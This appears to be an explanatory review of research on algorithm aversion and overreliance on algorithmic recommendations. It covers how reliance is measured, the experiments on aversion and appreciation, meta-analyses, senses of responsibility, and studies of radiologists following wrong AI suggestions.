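# Algorithm aversion and overreliance on algorithmic recommendations: the evidence, and what it means for responsibility

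## What do algorithm aversion and overreliance mean, and how are they measured?

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give a recommendation less weight because it comes from an algorithm, even when the algorithm is at least as accurate as the alternative. Overreliance is following an algorithm's recommendations more than their accuracy warrants, which in most experiments means accepting a wrong recommendation. Both can happen wherever software proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision, as when a doctor reads a scan after a program has marked a suspicious spot. Both make decisions less accurate and complicate the question of who should be held responsible for a mistake, since the person who approved the decision did not reach it alone.

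In this research, a recommendation (or advice, which means the same) is an output of an algorithm that a person may accept or reject before deciding. The person who receives it and makes the final choice is the decision-maker. Underreliance means rejecting a recommendation that was right, and overreliance means accepting one that was wrong. For example, a driver underrelies on her navigation app if it suggests a detour but she takes the road she has driven for ten years and spends forty minutes in a traffic jam. She overrelies on it if she drives past a closure sign into a street that closed that morning because the app's route goes that way.

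Whether she also showed algorithm aversion on Monday depends on how she would have treated the same tip from a passenger. If she would have dismissed that too, she is stubborn about her route but has nothing against algorithms in particular. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, so establishing it requires comparing how people respond to the same advice from different sources. Some people show the opposite, algorithm appreciation, and give the same recommendation more weight because an algorithm produced it.

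### Two lines of research

The worry that people reject good algorithms is older than the worry that they rely on algorithms too much. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of some twenty studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as who would complete a training course or break parole. In nearly every study the formula did as well as the clinicians or better. Many practitioners still trusted their own judgement, and psychologists puzzled over why for decades, though the name "algorithm aversion" only dates from a set of experiments in 2015.

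The opposite worry came from aviation. By the 1990s cockpit computers flew much of the route and monitored the engines, and crews sometimes failed to notice when the computers were wrong. In 1996 the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka used the term "automation bias" to describe how people let an automated cue replace their own search for information, and then take wrong actions or miss problems. A year later Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished "misuse", relying too much on automation, from "disuse", neglecting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) equates these with overreliance and underreliance, and treats them as opposite failures of the same interaction.

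Cockpit research also distinguished two kinds of error. An error of commission is doing something wrong because the system recommended it, as when a driver follows a navigation app into a closed street. An error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no warning, as when the driver does not stop for a low bridge that the app did not flag. Most of the recent experiments with artificial intelligence (AI) give a recommendation on every trial, so they record errors of commission but leave little room for errors of omission.

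The two traditions also measured performance differently. Meehl compared averages over many cases to ask which method a clinic should adopt, while the aviation researchers studied whether pilots caught individual machine failures. Much of the later confusion about what counts as too much reliance comes from this difference.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards the system, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the final decision follows the recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best decision. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but think a particular piece of advice is wrong. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*,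 describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance where time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also shape the decision.

What people report about their reliance on algorithms can be only loosely linked to what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' questionnaire scores for reliance on an AI system correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite their reservations about the system. So a survey in which most respondents say they distrust algorithms is weak evidence that they would ignore one, and a rise in reported trust does not show that anyone's decisions changed.

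### Answer, advice, answer again

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design, which psychologists first developed to study advice between people. The participant answers a question alone, sees a recommendation, and then answers again, free to keep or change the first answer. The difference between the two answers measures the advice's influence. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, meaning whether people accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones. Participants answered before seeing the advice in 20 of these experiments and saw the task and the recommendation together in four, some of which used both designs.

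When the answer is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose a participant estimates that a bus is carrying 40 passengers, sees an algorithm's estimate of 60, and changes her answer to 55. Her first estimate was 20 below the algorithm's and she moved up by 15, so her weight of advice is 15/20 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she moved halfway towards it, and 1 means she adopted it. The weight is above 1 if she overshoots the advice and below 0 if she moves away from it. If her first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined.

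To test for aversion, experimenters can give two groups identical advice and tell one group that it comes from a person and the other that it comes from an algorithm. If the second group gives the advice less weight on average, that is aversion, and if it gives more, that is appreciation. This comparison does not show whether either group gave the advice the weight it deserved. If the advice deserves a weight of 0.5, and people give it 0.8 when told it comes from a human expert and 0.7 when told it comes from an algorithm, they are averse to algorithms but still rely on this one too much.

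The weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the change made the estimate more accurate. The participant's move from 40 to 55 gives a weight of 0.75 however many passengers the bus was carrying. If there were 62, the move cut her error from 22 to 7, but if there were 38, it raised her error from 2 to 17.

Yes-or-no questions make it easier to bring correctness in. The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the person and the AI agree from the start, because there is no way to tell whose judgement the final answer then reflects. From the remaining four they build two rates:

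- relative AI reliance: of the cases with a wrong first answer and right advice, the share in which the person ends up with the right answer;
- relative self-reliance: of the cases with a right first answer and wrong advice, the share in which the person keeps the right answer.

A person who scores 100 per cent on both measures adopts every good correction and resists every bad one. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of their 22 studies used relative AI reliance, and further experiments, including *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), have adopted the definitions unchanged. The older practice was to count every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues object that this treats someone who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice the same as someone who would have been wrong anyway, and that the ethical difference between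 the two is large.

Their own experiment shows how to read the two rates, and how easy it is to misread them. About 200 online participants judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with the output of a text classifier. The classifier's accuracy was 86 per cent, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them, which gave them enough bad advice to study. In the group that saw bare recommendations, relative AI reliance was 29.59 per cent and relative self-reliance 71.87 per cent. (A second group also saw an explanation, meaning anything that accompanies a recommendation to give the reasons for it, here highlighted words.)

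When participants disagreed with the classifier, they switched to its answer about 30 per cent of the time if it was right and 28 per cent if it was wrong, a gap smaller than the standard errors of about three points. They mostly kept their first answer in both cases, which suggests that they were poor at telling right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues conclude that participants could recognise wrong advice to a high degree, because they resisted it 71.87 per cent of the time. But that rate means little unless it is compared with how often participants accepted right advice, and the same is true in reverse.

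Schoeffer and colleagues point out two limits of this design. People may anchor on their first answer, and many real decisions include no such answer because the recommendation is on the screen from the beginning. Asking for a person's own answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, an interface technique that makes people think before they can accept a recommendation. Designers use it to reduce overreliance, so experiments in this format may show less overreliance than the same people would display in ordinary use. In addition, 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis tested novices, and seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one.

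All of these measures also require a right answer to compare decisions with. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the output of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* makes a similar point about personal and moral advice. A person can surely rely too much on a chatbot's view of whether to leave a marriage, but neither of the two rates can measure that.

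### One hundred decisions

Where right answers exist, a small calculation shows what the measures do and don't capture. Take 100 yes-or-no decisions. An algorithm is right in 85 of them and a person, working alone, in 70, and their errors are independent, so that the person is no more likely to fail where the algorithm fails than elsewhere. On average:

- both are right in 59.5 cases (0.85 × 0.70);
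- only the algorithm is right in 25.5 (0.85 × 0.30);
- only the person is right in 10.5 (0.15 × 0.70);
- both are wrong in 4.5 (0.15 × 0.30).

The recommendation changes nothing in the 64 cases where the person and the algorithm agree. It can affect the outcome only in the 36 disagreements, where exactly one of the two is right. If the person adopts a share *a* of the algorithm's right answers in those cases and rejects a share *s* of its wrong ones, they make 59.5 + 25.5*a* + 10.5*s* correct decisions. These shares are the two rates from the last section.

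| What the person does when they disagree | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Share of disagreements in which the person follows | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70 |
| Always follows | 100% | 0% | 100% | 85 |
| Follows 80% at random | 80% | 20% | 80% | 82 |
| Follows 90% when the algorithm is right, 50% when it is wrong | 90% | 50% | 78% | 87.7 |
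| Follows exactly when the algorithm is right | 100% | 100% | 71% | 95.5 |

The people in the rows for 82 and 87.7 follow the algorithm about equally often, in 80 and 78 per cent of disagreements, but the second makes almost six more correct decisions in a hundred. Someone who follows at random makes between 70 and 85 correct decisions in a hundred, depending on how often she follows, and cannot beat the algorithm. The person who reaches 87.7 does beat it, even though she still accepts half of the wrong recommendations that she could have corrected.

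Schoeffer and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a smaller example. An AI is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no recommendations, and a person follows 7 of the 10. Her reliance is 70 per cent whichever 7 she follows, but all 10 decisions are correct if she follows the 7 right recommendations, and only 4 are correct if she follows the 3 wrong ones and 4 of the right ones.

How often a person follows the advice still matters. Going from never following it to always following it adds 15 correct decisions here, and a person with the two rates from the hotel-review experiment would get only about 75 right, ten fewer than by always following. Because the algorithm is the better judge, a person who resists half of its wrong advice must still adopt about 79 per cent of its right advice to match the result of always following it. But changing only how often a person follows advice can at best raise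 accuracy to that of the person or the algorithm, whichever is better. To do better than both, the person has to tell good advice from bad.

The assumption of independent errors favors the person, because difficult cases are often difficult for everyone. If the person also failed on all 15 cases the algorithm gets wrong, even perfect choices between the two answers could not bring the total above 85, and the person would do best to follow the algorithm every time.

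### A wrong outcome and a wrong policy

The person in the table who always follows the algorithm accepts 15 wrong recommendations, and in 10.5 of those cases her own answer was right. By the usual count, she overrelies whenever the algorithm is wrong. But suppose neither the cases nor her own confidence helps her tell which of the 36 disagreements the algorithm gets right. Then her policy, the rule she applies across cases, is the best one available, even though it produces 15 wrong decisions. No other way of choosing between the two answers would yield more correct decisions on average.

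Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, separate two ways of judging reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she deferred when the AI could be expected to do better than she would, and not otherwise. They imagine a person who is right 60 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time. If the person is unsure and defers in a case where the AI happens to be wrong, her reliance counts as inappropriate when graded by outcome, though almost anyone would call it sensible. In their other example, two loan applications are identical in every recorded detail and the AI predicts repayment for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. Graded by outcome, accepting the advice is appropriate for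 the first application and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told the two apart.

Fok and Weld acknowledge that grading by strategy is difficult because the expected result depends on what information is taken into account. If the driver's app has an excellent record, that record justifies following it on an ordinary evening, but not once there is a sign in front of her saying the street is closed. Whether a policy was reasonable depends on what the person could have noticed about the case at hand, which is much harder to establish than whether the answer was wrong.

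Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, turn this idea into a measurement. They start from a contradiction in the literature. When a person with AI help does worse than the AI alone, the natural diagnosis is underreliance, since deferring would have been better. But when researchers go through the errors one by one, they often find that most come from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. The person who follows the algorithm at random in 80 per cent of disagreements shows how both diagnoses can seem true. She gets 82 cases right where the algorithm gets 85, so she should have followed it more. Yet of her 18 errors, 12.9 are wrong recommendations she accepted and only 5.1 are right ones she rejected.

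They address this problem by comparing the real person with an imaginary rational one, who sees the same case and the same two answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information, and picks the one more likely to be right. This comparison produces four scores.

- The *baseline* is what the rational decision-maker gets by always siding with the same party, without looking at individual cases. In the example it is 85.
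- The *benchmark* is what she gets by choosing case by case. If the cases contain enough information to settle every disagreement, it is 95.5.
- The *constrained benchmark* is the best she could do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does.
- The last is the real person's own score.

The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it measures how much a person loses by following too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it measures how much a person loses by following in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from baseline to benchmark, here 10.5, so that different experiments can be compared. For the person who follows at random 80 per cent of the time, the constrained benchmark is 92.2. She loses 3.3 correct decisions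 by following too often and 10.2 by following in the wrong cases. The more discerning person, whose actual score is 87.7, loses 2.7 and 5.1 respectively.

The benchmark depends on how much the cases reveal about whether the person or the algorithm is right. If they reveal nothing, benchmark and baseline are both 85, the appropriate level of reliance is 100 per cent, and the same person who follows the algorithm 80 per cent of the time now follows it too rarely. Judging whether a given amount of reliance is excessive therefore requires knowing what information the cases contained.

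Guo and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), people answered multiple-choice questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations from the AI had failed to help because they made people overrely on it. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. That result may be partly an artefact, because the main analysis assumed that a perfect reasoner could settle every disagreement, which overstates how much better people could have judged when to follow the AI. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious benchmark. In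 another of the experiments, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten their actual performance under every form of assistance. Such an experiment can reveal underreliance, but it gives people almost no chance to show that their judgement adds anything.

### Four senses of responsibility

How far a person is responsible for a result depends partly on how she relied on the recommendation. "Responsible" has several meanings, and in these cases a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose the driver who turned into the closed street injures a road worker.

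She is causally responsible because her turn contributed to the injury. The outdated map also contributed, as did anyone who should have reported the closure and didn't. An experiment that records a person's answer before and after advice covers part of this by showing whether the advice changed what the person did.

Moral responsibility, which is narrower, means being someone it is appropriate to praise or blame. Philosophers usually take it to require control over the outcome and knowledge of what one is doing. The driver was steering, so the harder question is what she knew or should have known, and the sign matters more to that question than the app's general record. When no person seems to meet both conditions, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

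Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A driver has to watch the road whatever the screen shows, and a radiologist has to read the scan. A role can also give people a duty of oversight that they have little real power to carry out. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

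Legal responsibility, or liability, is a duty under the law to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it. It may fall on the driver, the developer (the organisation that built the app) or the deployer (the organisation that put it to use, such as a taxi firm that makes its drivers follow the app's routes). A court can order a company to pay even if nobody there did anything blameworthy. A person can also deserve blame for a lapse that breaks no law.

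## When do people reject algorithmic advice, and when do they prefer it?

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which named the phenomenon, reports an experiment in which participants played a business school admissions officer. They read the application files of real students who had since graduated, with details such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how well each student had done relative to classmates. A statistical model built on the records of past students made the same predictions from the same information. Participants then chose one forecaster, themselves or the model, for all of the next ten students, and earned a dollar for each of that forecaster's predictions that was within five percentiles of the truth.

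Before the bet, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how the student had done. Others saw the model's 15 forecasts beside the true results, or saw both the model's forecasts and their own. A control group made no practice forecasts and saw none of the model's before choosing.

Participants in every group would have done better to bet on the model. Its forecasts correlated with the real outcomes at r = 0.53, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In the first study, the model would have earned the average participant $1.78, compared with $1.38 from their own forecasts. But people who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own larger mistakes didn't significantly reduce participants' willingness to bet on themselves.

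Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts. They found it again with 1,446 people online, who ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers and made nearly twice the model's error. Across all five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform. (In the smaller of the two airline studies this last difference was not statistically significant, but in the larger one it was.)

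### Reasonable doubts and a bad bet

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable. In the larger airline study, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but the actual figure was 6. People who had watched both forecasters expected about 16, which was closer but still far too high. They also estimated their own average error at 8.3 ranks, which was almost exactly right, and the model's at 6.5, when it was 4.4. So on average they still thought the model was more accurate than they were, but they underestimated by how much.

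Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, particularly if they had seen the model perform. So these averages probably don't just reflect a group of people who believed they were better than the model. Most people apparently needed more confidence in the model than in the human before they would bet on it.

However, many people still chose the algorithm after seeing it err. In the larger airline study, among people who expected the model to make perfect predictions more often than they would, 55 per cent bet on it after seeing its forecasts, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not seen them.

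People may give more weight to a model's mistakes than to their own because they expect to learn from theirs and expect the model to keep making the same ones. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants rated the model as better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but rated people as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. These ratings were only an exploratory measure, so they suggest this explanation but don't test it.

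### One estimate and one piece of advice

Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) reported the opposite preference in *Algorithm Appreciation*. They asked people to make an estimate, showed them a piece of advice, and let them revise their estimate. Everyone saw the same number, but some were told it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true in the main experiments, because the algorithm averaged other people's estimates. The table gives the average weight of advice.

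| What participants estimated | Advice from people | Advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| The weight of a person in a photograph | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| The chart position of pop songs | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How a stranger would rate a possible date | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The photograph again, with one other participant as the human adviser | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result for the dating task. On average, they expected people to give less weight to the algorithm than to the human advisers.

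People can show algorithm appreciation and still give an algorithm's advice too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, the human advice came from one randomly chosen person, and the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314. Ideally, participants would have given one stranger's estimate about the same weight as their own, or 0.5, and the average of 314 estimates a weight close to 1. The actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the stranger's, but it fell further short of the ideal.

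Experts did not share this preference. Logg and colleagues compared 70 professionals in American national security with 301 members of the public on the photograph task and three real forecasts, such as whether Britain would formally start to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than those of the public who received algorithmic advice.

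The experts dismissed human advice too, so this doesn't meet the definition of algorithm aversion, even though it looks similar. The accuracy result rests on only three forecasts, and for one of them the advice was poor, giving a 12 per cent chance to an event that happened. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that their two samples probably differed in many ways besides expertise.

### How both results can be true

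In one experiment, Logg and colleagues reused the airline task from 2015 but gave participants no feedback. 88 per cent of people tied their bonus to the algorithm rather than to another participant's estimate, and 66 per cent chose it over their own estimate. The control groups in 2015 had also preferred the model or been indifferent. Both papers therefore suggest that people are quite willing to use an algorithm before they have seen it fail. Logg and colleagues complain that later authors nevertheless often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general.

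The gap between 88 and 66 per cent reflects people's attachment to their own judgement. When people choose between themselves and an algorithm, their choice depends on their opinion of themselves as well as their opinion of algorithms, and someone who bets on her own forecast may simply be overconfident. Comparing responses to identical advice under two labels removes this problem, because a participant's opinion of herself is the same whichever label she reads.

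The two designs also give participants different options. In the 2015 experiments, participants had to hand over all ten forecasts or none, while in the advice experiments they could move part of the way towards the advice. Suppose a participant gives her own estimate 55 per cent of the weight and an algorithm's 45 per cent, but would have given a human adviser's only 30 per cent. In an advice experiment, she would count as appreciating algorithms. If she had to choose one forecaster, she might well choose herself, and an experimenter could then describe her as averse to algorithms.

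The last difference is whether people have seen the algorithm err, and it is probably the most important one outside the laboratory. Logg and colleagues point out that many decisions give no quick feedback. An employer never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed, and a climate forecast may take decades to check. When results arrive quickly, as with traffic or sales, the 2015 findings are the better guide. Even then, people don't always respond to errors in the same way. Logg and colleagues cite work from the late 1990s in which people agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human, and still did after seeing the system err.

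### Capable machines and personal decisions

Research on medicine and taste had already found more resistance to algorithms in decisions about the participant's own life, which neither team was mainly studying. In a 2006 experiment that Logg and colleagues describe, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a recommendation to have an operation more often when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni and colleagues attributed this reluctance to patients' worry that a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Noah Castelo and colleagues found that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective.

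But songs and romantic attraction seem subjective too, and people in the advice experiments preferred the algorithm for both. One possible explanation, which Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* passes on, is that those participants were judging on behalf of somebody else. A participant guessing whether a stranger called Julia would enjoy a dinner date was predicting someone else's taste, and the answer didn't affect the participant's own evening.

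Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, tried to explain these findings with a single theory. They combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants, all comparing how people responded to AI and to humans in the same role. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't require attention to the individual. Otherwise, people prefer the human.

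MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples from the research. People tend to prefer AI for forecasting a product's sales, which AI can do well and which needs little personal attention. AI can match or beat people at diagnosing skin cancer, but patients want someone to consider their particular case. Running an experiment with human participants needs little personal attention, but AI hasn't proved that it can do the job, so people want a human there as well.

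The pooled results fit the proposal. People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans in all other cases (d = −0.50), though both effects are modest. The statistic d measures the gap between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 64 per cent of the time. At a d of 0.27, the AI's rating would be higher about 58 per cent of the time.

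The paper's supplement breaks the results down further, here with eight extreme values removed:

| Is AI seen as more capable? | Is personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average effect (d) | Expected range for 80% of similar studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

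The ranges in the last column show that even where the account predicts a preference for AI, a new study could easily find the reverse. The range is entirely on one side of zero only for tasks at which AI seems capable but which call for personal treatment, and that row is based on just 27 results.

Qin and colleagues also found that a simpler idea, that people like algorithms for analytical tasks and dislike them for emotional ones, didn't predict when people would prefer AI. On average, people still slightly preferred humans for analytical tasks that did not require personal treatment.

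The evidence for this account has two limitations. First, coders hired for the meta-analysis, rather than the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, and two people can see the same task differently. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter regards sorting CVs as impersonal, while the applicants regard their own CVs as very personal. Second, the articles in the meta-analysis appeared between 2000 and 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot built on a large language model. If using chatbots has since convinced people that AI is capable at more tasks, the account implies that they should now prefer AI for more of the impersonal ones but still want a human where they expect personal treatment.

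### What people say and what they do

Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes, such as ratings of trust, than in studies that measured behaviour, such as choosing the AI. If anything, favourable opinions in these studies overstated people's willingness to use AI. This complicates the usual picture, in which people follow advice from algorithms they say they distrust. Since both can happen, surveys can overstate or understate how much people will rely on an algorithm.

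Appreciation was also stronger when each participant judged only the human or only the AI, instead of comparing them directly. The choice of design can thus shift the result even when the task stays the same. (Logg and colleagues checked this for the photograph task and still found that 75 per cent of people chose the algorithm when they could pick their adviser.)

People also showed more appreciation for physical robots than for software, and more in countries with low unemployment. Jackson Lu, who co-wrote the paper, said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people who fear being replaced are less likely to embrace AI. Aversion was stronger in countries with high levels of education and internet use. These comparisons between countries don't show that educated people are more averse than less educated people in the same country, or that unemployment itself changes attitudes.

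A separate meta-analysis bears more directly on responsibility because it distinguishes people who only judge advice (bystanders) from people who must decide whether to follow it (decision-makers). According to the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, bystanders showed no significant preference between human and AI content, while decision-makers generally preferred human advice. For example, people rated an AI's health plan as highly as a human's if they did not have to act on it, but were more likely to adopt the human's plan. The preference for human advice weakened when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance.

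That last condition helps reconcile these results with the advice experiments. Participants in those experiments also had to act on what they read, and they could win a small prize for a good answer, but the weight of a stranger in a photograph did not affect their lives.

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results covering more than 119,000 people and found a small overall reluctance to accept AI that had been decreasing. This is compatible with the larger effects in the other meta-analysis, because the average combines tasks for which people want AI with tasks for which they don't, and so depends on which tasks researchers studied. The decline could mean that people have become more accepting of AI, or that later studies tested better systems or less sensitive uses. Li and colleagues count both favourable attitudes and decisions to use AI as acceptance, so a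 decline in reluctance need not mean an equal change in behaviour.

*Rethinking AI Aversion in Tourism* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also finds that aversion depends on the setting. It was stronger in luxury and high-stakes travel, and weaker or even reversed in standardised hotels and in very embarrassing situations, where a guest may be glad that no person is there to judge her. Tourists were more averse to AI that was embodied or highly human-like, whereas Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for software.

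### Making people more willing to use algorithms

If people abandon algorithms because they want some control over the result, giving them a little might persuade them to use one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016, published in a journal in 2018). In three studies, participants again chose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's, with money at stake. They found that people will use imperfect algorithms, in the words of the subtitle, "if they can (even slightly) modify them".

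Letting people adjust an algorithm's forecasts slightly appeals to designers because changes of only a few points preserve most of a good algorithm's accuracy. But the same limit prevents a person from doing much to correct a forecast that is badly wrong. She may feel involved in the decision while having very little power over the outcome, which matters when someone later asks who was in charge.

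Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 results from 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion. The overall effect was 0.23, about as modest as the preferences measured in the other meta-analyses. Changes to the setting in which people encounter the algorithm worked best, with an effect of 0.55. Capogrosso and colleagues consider two such changes especially promising: telling people how many others found the algorithm useful, and describing the task in more objective terms.

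*In Praise of Computation* reports that people in a range of settings were about equally split between preferring a human and preferring an algorithm. Learning something about the algorithm persuaded a significant number of people to move towards it, but a significant number did not change their minds.

None of these methods is designed to make people accept only the algorithm's correct advice. Telling someone that thousands of users found an algorithm helpful doesn't help her judge whether its answer in the present case is right. If the message persuades her, she will also accept more of the algorithm's mistakes, unless she has some other way of spotting them.

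### Distrust and the next wrong answer

The driver from the first section shows how aversion and overreliance can occur in the same person. In a survey, she says she would rather get directions from someone who knows the town than from an app. One morning the app sends her into a traffic jam, and she takes her usual route to work for the rest of the week. On Saturday she visits an unfamiliar town, opens the same app, and follows it into a street that closed that morning.

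The survey asked about algorithms in general, and her answer had no consequences for her. On the way to work, she had a route of her own and had just been stuck in traffic because of the app's mistake. On Saturday she had no route of her own. She knew from the traffic jam that the app could be wrong, but that gave her no particular reason to think it was wrong about this street.

In the first section's example of a hundred decisions, the person and the algorithm disagree 36 times. The algorithm is right in 25.5 of those cases and the person in 10.5. Suppose she used to follow the algorithm every time, but after seeing it err she follows it in only half of the disagreements, chosen at random. She then rejects about 13 right recommendations and avoids about 5 wrong ones, so her correct decisions fall from 85 to 77.5 per hundred. She still accepts about 5 other wrong recommendations in cases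 where her own answer would have been right.

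## How often do people follow recommendations that are wrong?

In the hotel-review experiment from the first section, participants who began with the right answer gave it up for wrong advice about 28 per cent of the time. They were members of the public, judging reviews that had no bearing on their lives. Doctors can draw on training and experience when a recommendation is wrong, and several research teams have tested how much this protects them.

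Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and rate them on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting what a mammogram shows. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system but actually simulated by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

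| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that put an image in too high a category. In a clinic, this error can bring a healthy woman back for further tests.

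The suggestions were wrong for 30 per cent of the test images, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes as far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. This difference limits what the experiment can show about total harm. From the percentages in the table, inexperienced radiologists got about 62 per cent of the 40 test images right, but would have got 70 per cent right by copying every suggestion. If a system were wrong on only 5 images in 100 and they responded to its suggestions in the same way, they would get about 77 right, and wrong suggestions would account for only about 4 of their 23 errors.

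Radiologists might respond differently in practice, though. A radiologist who rarely sees a system fail has less reason to check it, so a wrong suggestion could be more likely to mislead her than in the experiment. Her mistakes would also have consequences for real patients.

### Radiologists with and without AI

The inexperienced radiologists saw an AI suggestion with every image, so the 80 per cent in the table is their accuracy with correct suggestions, and the 20 per cent is their accuracy with wrong ones. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared these results with radiologists working without AI, the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reports. The 60-point gap may therefore combine the benefit of correct suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. For example, if the inexperienced group would have rated 60 per cent correctly on their own, correct suggestions added 20 points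 and wrong ones took away 40.

Another 2023 experiment, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, included that baseline. Radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays, sometimes with AI results and sometimes without. Without AI, they missed 2.7 per cent of abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7 and 33.0 per cent, depending on how the experimenters presented the results. False alarms rose from 51.4 per cent without AI to between 80.5 and 86.0 per cent when the AI wrongly reported an abnormality. The wrong results therefore led radiologists to make mistakes in roughly 18 to 35 more cases per hundred than when they worked without AI.

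A newer study used a commercial AI system. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham had ten mammogram readers examine a set of images unaided, and again with the AI six weeks later. The final analysis covered 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The readers typically found 71 per cent of those cancers unaided, but only 39 per cent with the AI.

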